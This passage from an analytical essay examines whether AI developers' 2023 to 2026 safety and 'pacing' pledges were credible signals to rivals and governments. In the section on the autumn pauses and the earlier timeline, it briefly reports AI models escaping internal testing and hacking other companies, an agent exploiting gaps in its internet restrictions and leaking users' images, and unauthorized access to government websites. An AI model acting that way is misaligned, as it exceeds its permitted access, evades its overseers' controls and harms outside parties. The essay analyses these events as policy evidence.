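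The model fits claims that China won't slow down only partly, however. The provocateur in the model reveals something about its own side, while these claims are about the other side. A closer match would be an insider's public remark that Washington would abandon all restraint at the first sign of Chinese progress, because Beijing would learn from it how easily the United States is frightened. In the model, everyone also knows what the provocateur wants, but some people who say China won't slow down may sincerely believe it, and they may be right.

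It also matters whether AI competition is a stag hunt or a game of chicken. In chicken, the model's hawkish speaker has no influence, but a pacifist does, because a peace rally in A emboldens B, and A then backs down.

Amodei's statements about China don't fit the provocateur's role well. He writes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, which could alarm Beijing. But he also calls for coordination with China on safety and praises the White House for steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Someone trying to start a race would have little reason to suggest the other side can be a partner.

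### What can a listener check from the words and incentives?

A rival that can't verify a pledge can still ask who would gain if it were believed and then broken, what has to happen before it applies, and whether anyone could recognize a breach. The answers are quite different for each of the three steps in Amodei's September plan.

| Step | What has to happen first | What would count as a breach | Gain from being believed and breaking it |
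|---|---|---|---|
| Admit outside evaluators | Nothing | Evaluators absent or shut out | Probably small |
| Agree on limits with other companies | Rivals agree, with government support for some limits | Unclear until they set the limits | Potentially large |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | Governments agree | Depends on the agreement | Potentially large |

A condition can make a pledge more believable or less. "I will hold back if you do" matches what a coordination type wants, and is easier to believe than an unconditional promise to hold back. But a racer can safely promise almost anything if the condition is unlikely to be met. Suppose a company says it will slow down only if three rivals agree and Congress passes a law. If each rival independently has a 70% chance of agreeing and Congress independently has a 30% chance of acting, the company will have to honor or break its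 promise only about 10% of the time. A condition that the listener can meet by itself is a better test, because the speaker must then expect the listener to meet it and see whether the speaker holds back.

Precision matters because nobody can catch a company breaking a promise to take "adequate time" over safety, whereas a promise to delay a named model by three months can be checked. When a company describes how dangerous its technology is, some vagueness may be unavoidable, since rivals wouldn't believe an exact figure. It has less excuse for being vague about its own conduct, although antitrust risk may partly explain this. A precise pledge can still be insincere, especially if it concerns something the company would have done regardless.

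The offer to admit evaluators does best on all three questions, but it also gives a rival the least reason to slow down, since a company can admit evaluators and still race. A promise to limit speed would matter most to a rival, but it is also the promise a racing company would most like its rival to believe.

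## What did the safety pledges of AI developers and governments tell their rivals?

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made the first joint pledges by AI companies. They told the White House that they would make sure their products were safe before release and would accept third-party oversight, but they didn't promise to limit their speed. Their commitments didn't depend on what rivals did. Improve the News' *Leading tech firms agree to White House AI safeguards* noted that the commitments also left open who would hold the companies accountable. A company determined to race could sign them as easily as a cautious one, so rivals could learn very little from a signature.

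Sixteen companies eventually joined the White House's voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored them on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about half of the possible points, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Some of the 11 may have protected their weights well without disclosing it, and a rival would also have had difficulty telling them from companies that had neglected protection.

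### Promises to stop, and how they changed

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, Britain's technology secretary said that, in extreme cases, they had committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. But each company would judge for itself when the risks were too high, so a rival that saw a signatory go ahead with a model could conclude either that the model was safe enough or that the company had set itself an easy test.

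Anthropic had already made a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures, with almost no exception for what competitors were doing. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing rapidly. Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. OpenAI had moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

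These revisions made the promises weaker but easier to believe. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, a developer does better by holding back against a racing rival only if its loss from a catastrophe, D, is above 190. A developer with a D of 100 that had promised to stop whatever its rival did would want to break that promise as soon as the rival raced, so the rival had little reason to rely on it. A promise to stop if the rival also stops matches what a coordination type wants to do.

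A committed racer would also want the new wording, so it doesn't show which type Anthropic is. But rivals did learn that a company may withdraw a promise about its own conduct when keeping it becomes a burden. Anthropic announced the change, which does less damage to its credibility than quietly breaking the promise would have.

### How four companies came to agree in nine hours

By September 2026, AI companies had plenty of reasons besides one another's promises to talk about slowing down. In June, the US government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). In July, the public learned that models at both companies had escaped internal testing and hacked other companies (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #78*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that month, and Anthropic,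 Google and OpenAI were discussing one before the September statements (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said the two companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly (PBS, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

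Unlike an executive's essay, this warning was a costly signal. Coxon left two months before receiving any equity and told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Someone who thought the danger was hype would have had good reason to stay two more months. The warning may also have been more useful to rivals than a chief executive's, because Coxon had seen both companies from the inside. But Coxon reported that both were racing, which would make each less willing to hold back.

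Four days later, the companies' leaders spoke, in the order that Berkowitz set out:

| Time on September 12 (Eastern) | Speaker | Position on slowing down | Action promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow the pace | Admit outside evaluators now; limit speed together with others |
| 11:00 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agrees on the need to pace | Admit evaluators too |
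| 7:00 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Right direction, but the details need work | None |

Nobody in this exchange promised to slow down by a specific amount. Letting evaluators in was the only action anyone promised to take without waiting for others.

Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown no longer than American companies' lead over China. He argued that a longer one would let Chinese projects pull ahead and create a serious security risk. If the lead were nine months, for example, rivals could not expect Anthropic to support a longer delay. This condition makes the pledge more believable because the sacrifice is limited, but it also lets the company back out based on its own estimate of the lead.

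Amodei explained that he changed his position because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, so a slowdown made little sense then, whereas he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Support for a pause is more informative from someone who has rejected earlier calls than from someone who endorses every call, as long as the new reasons aren't just a cover for new interests. Critics disagree about what those interests were. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as winning the race at the time, whereas Mowshowitz thinks it was struggling that quarter. The disagreement matters because a company that asks for a slowdown is offering to give up a lead only if it has one.

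Musk's record is a reason not to take such statements at face value. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and the same year he founded a competing lab, xAI. According to Berkowitz, he had pointedly stayed out of industry-wide calls for a slowdown before September 2026. His endorsement was therefore surprising, which can make a message informative, but it did not commit his company to anything.

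### Why the order of the statements matters

Later endorsements probably carried less information than earlier ones. Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be cautious or racing. Before many others have spoken, a cautious company would endorse the essay 90% of the time and a racing one 60%. An endorsement then raises the listener's belief that the company is cautious from 50% to 60%. Once two or three rivals have endorsed the essay, staying silent looks bad, so the rates might rise to 95% and 90%. An endorsement would then raise the belief only from 50% to 51%. These numbers are invented, but they show why four statements on one day shouldn't count as four independent pieces of evidence.

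Hassabis, who spoke last, is a partial exception because he had made his own proposal in July, before the pressure of that week. His July essay is probably better evidence of his views than his September post.

Few prominent people in the industry declined. Parekh lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who agreed, and notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days before the essay appeared. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a refusal is reassuring when it comes from a developer that would hold back if it were sure its rival would too. Huang doesn't fit that description well, because Nvidia sells chips to the companies in the race and gains when they all spend more. Berkowitz's account of the day includes no statement from Meta, which doesn't necessarily mean that Meta refused.

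The companies may also have agreed because they had all reacted to the same events. Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks, in a post quoted in Manton Reece's blog entry *Pacing the Frontier*. He had already said in an interview on September 11, the day before Amodei's essay came out, that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, so that decision can't have been a response to the essay. Postponing the sale could be a real sacrifice for a company that needs capital to race, though OpenAI could still raise money privately.

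Altman's promise on evaluators is the clearest case of one company's statement changing what another company said. He copied a specific proposal two and a half hours after Amodei published it. Three days later, OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER act, a bipartisan House proposal to require outside evaluators at leading labs, as Rubio-Licht reports. If OpenAI meant to shut evaluators out, it would have had little reason to support a law requiring it to let them in, unless it expected the law to fail.

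Still, this was the easiest part of the plan to match. Amodei's pledge worked here partly because the other side could copy it without falling behind. A rival learned that OpenAI was willing to be watched, but not that it would slow down. Altman said the shift toward safety would mean giving something up, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), but he didn't say how much OpenAI was willing to give up.

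### What made the companies act that autumn?

The companies took several cautious steps between August and December. Most of them have an explanation that doesn't involve trust in a rival:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some training | Came before the September pledges |
| September 12 | OpenAI promises to admit evaluators | Amodei's essay |
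| September 20 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its strongest models until October 1 | Safety incidents |
| September 28 | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Government |
| November 30 | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait and reveals a training delay | No incident, according to the company |
| November 30 | OpenAI calls for limits on superintelligence | Possibly Amodei's second essay |
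| December 3 | White House announces a deadline for hiring auditors | Government |

OpenAI's September pause followed a series of safety incidents, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), citing TechCrunch. In one, an agent that was supposed to be practicing searches exploited a gap in its internet restrictions and reached public chatbot services, and users' images leaked as a result. Others involved unauthorized access to government websites. Because the pause began only eight days after Altman endorsed pacing, it could easily be mistaken for the first result of the September pledges.

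OpenAI says that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If so, the pause shows that the company will sometimes give up time after its own systems misbehave, but not that it would do so because Anthropic had. The September pledges could have made the decision easier, for instance by reassuring OpenAI's managers that competitors wouldn't exploit the pause, but the incidents alone are enough to explain it.

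The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company shelved it because it fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI might have done this purely to protect its customers and its reputation.

Competition continued after the September pledges. Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. None of these releases broke a pledge, because Amodei had written that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which makes it very easy to support. If no release could count as a breach, rivals can't learn much from the absence of breaches.

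### What could a signature at the White House reveal?

On September 29, 17 days after the companies' leaders called for a slower pace, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) calls it "morally binding." The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law later.

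Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A rival that had believed the September 12 statements now had to reconcile them with this message. The easiest explanation is that the companies were addressing frightened employees and voters, among others, on September 12 and a president who dismisses such fears on September 29. Companies that adapt their statements to each audience give competitors little reason to rely on either one.

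Rivals also learned less from the signatures than they would have from unprompted pledges, because refusing the president in front of the cameras would have hurt any company, whether it was cautious or racing. Nvidia is one of the six companies carrying out the Accord, even though its chief executive had dissented from the calls for a slowdown, so a company didn't have to be willing to slow down in order to sign.

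The Accord may prove more informative through the actions it requires of the companies. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by January 31, 2027. Others can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But since every company faces the same deadline from the same government, meeting it would mainly show that the company wants to stay on good terms with the White House, and missing it would reveal more.

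Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't change a company's behavior by themselves. She wants measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks. The last matters most to a rival, which learns nothing from an audit whose results stay inside the company.

### The second exchange

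Eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei made more specific promises. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The company also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January.

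Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes the company as saying that the delay was mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic says that no particular incident prompted it. That makes the delay the best candidate in the record for a voluntary sacrifice, although better security also protects the company's property.

Anthropic's waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants for everyone. He proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so Anthropic would wait about four to six times as long if the law bound its competitors too. A coordination type would behave this way, but so might a racer that expected Congress never to pass the law.

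Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost too short to deserve comment. Over six more generations of models, a number he uses for illustration, the waits would total 84 days. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, and Amodei said it could get longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). A rival should treat the current 14 days as evidence of how much Anthropic will give up alone, and the possible increase as cheap talk.

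Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially for a newly listed company whose shares had been volatile. But in Farrell and Gibbons's model, investors can make a public claim of caution credible to rivals only if they punish a racer for making it, and there was no sign of punishment here.

OpenAI replied within hours, but this time it answered specific steps with a general proposal. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, to be raised as confidence in safety grew. They want AI labs to agree on such limits and show they have suitable safeguards before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They wrote that shared standards would keep cautious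 companies from falling behind.

Rivals would struggle to check compliance with such limits. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the score is hard to compare between labs and misses much of what models gain from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures came from its internal code, as 凤凰网 notes, so outsiders couldn't reproduce them. Pachocki's candor counts in OpenAI's favor, since a company that wanted a meaningless limit would have had no reason to point out its measure's weaknesses.

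In September, OpenAI matched a concrete offer. In November, when the offer involved giving up time, it replied with a proposal for everyone. OpenAI may have believed after the September pause that it had already done its share, but we would also expect this difference if rivals responded to words only when responding required little sacrifice.

### What rivals could see and outsiders could not

Outsiders cannot observe what the leaders of AI companies came to believe about one another. Historians have the same problem with governments, but Trager could read what British officials wrote to their own cabinet. The nearest equivalent here would be a company's internal messages about a competitor's pledge, which may become public only through leaks or lawsuits.

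Conduct is hidden too. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office (2026) complained that the company had withheld the logs he asked for and hadn't fully answered most of his questions, including one about how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized limits. A competitor presumably couldn't get this information by asking either.

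The waiting period is just as hard to observe, because no competitor can see whether Anthropic's researchers are using a new model on its tenth day. Amodei's embedded evaluators could see this, and he describes them as the key to verifying any pledge about pace. He says Anthropic had begun working with them by the end of November. If they publish what they find, rivals will be able to use those findings to check the company's later promises.

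But rivals probably know more than the public does. Researchers move between companies, as Coxon did, and take their impressions with them. The companies also talk in private. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that in October Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals for pacing that the industry had discussed. Both the Birmingham experiment and the Berlin crisis suggest that private conversation can carry more information than public statements, so the public record may understate how much these companies have learned about one another, though it could equally omit broken promises.

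Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses Anthropic's claim to have given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. Only a chosen sacrifice is evidence of the company's type, and from outside it looks the same as a forced one.

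### What Washington and Beijing heard

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* connects the meeting with Washington's growing attention to what new American models could do in cyberattacks. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Neither step committed either country to slow down AI development.

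Parekh writes that neither Washington nor Beijing made a similar pledge after the companies' September statements, and Berkowitz saw no sign of a comparable shift in China. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They thought the necessary tools didn't exist yet, so even a sincere government might hesitate to promise what it couldn't check.

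Chinese officials also had to decide which Americans to believe. The leaders of American AI companies said they feared a catastrophe, while the Trump administration made clear that it didn't think AI posed that kind of risk, as Rubio-Licht notes. In one respect the denial is more credible than the fear. A government that wanted China to relax would gain by sounding frightened, so playing down the danger gives up that advantage. If Chinese officials take the administration at its word, they should conclude that it sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would keep racing even if China stopped. But the administration was also speaking to American voters and investors, and it supported the hotline, so its statements may not reflect its private estimate of the risk.

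Amodei's essays are also an ambiguous message to Beijing. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on exports of AI chips. China could see this as an attempt to slow it down through both the safety agreement and the export controls. But he says openly that he wants America to stay ahead, which suggests he is sincere, since someone trying to deceive Beijing would probably have left that out.

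He ranks possible agreements by difficulty, ABC News reports. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be the hardest. The ranking fits the theory. Neither country would gain much by secretly helping terrorists make a pathogen, so each can believe the other's promise not to. A promise to keep to a speed limit is harder to believe, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive lead.

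Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares such a slowdown to Cold War limits on missiles. If so, rivals would be less tempted to cheat. But this is hard to reconcile with his warning that falling behind China would be a serious security risk, because if a small lead matters that much, a small violation does too.

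Musk proposed that American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones test each other's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. The companies could then rely less on one another's word, because each side would have direct evidence of the danger. The tests would also show everyone who was ahead, which in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can make a close race more reckless.

The hotline is a more modest step, but it could give the two governments practice in believing each other. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network by accident. Washington would want Beijing to know that it wasn't an attack, but it would say the same if it had ordered one, so the denial alone shouldn't convince Beijing. A message that also explained how to detect and stop the agent would be more convincing, because sending it would undermine a deliberate attack. Reporting the accident before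 Beijing noticed it would also be more convincing, because Washington would be admitting something embarrassing that it could have kept quiet about.
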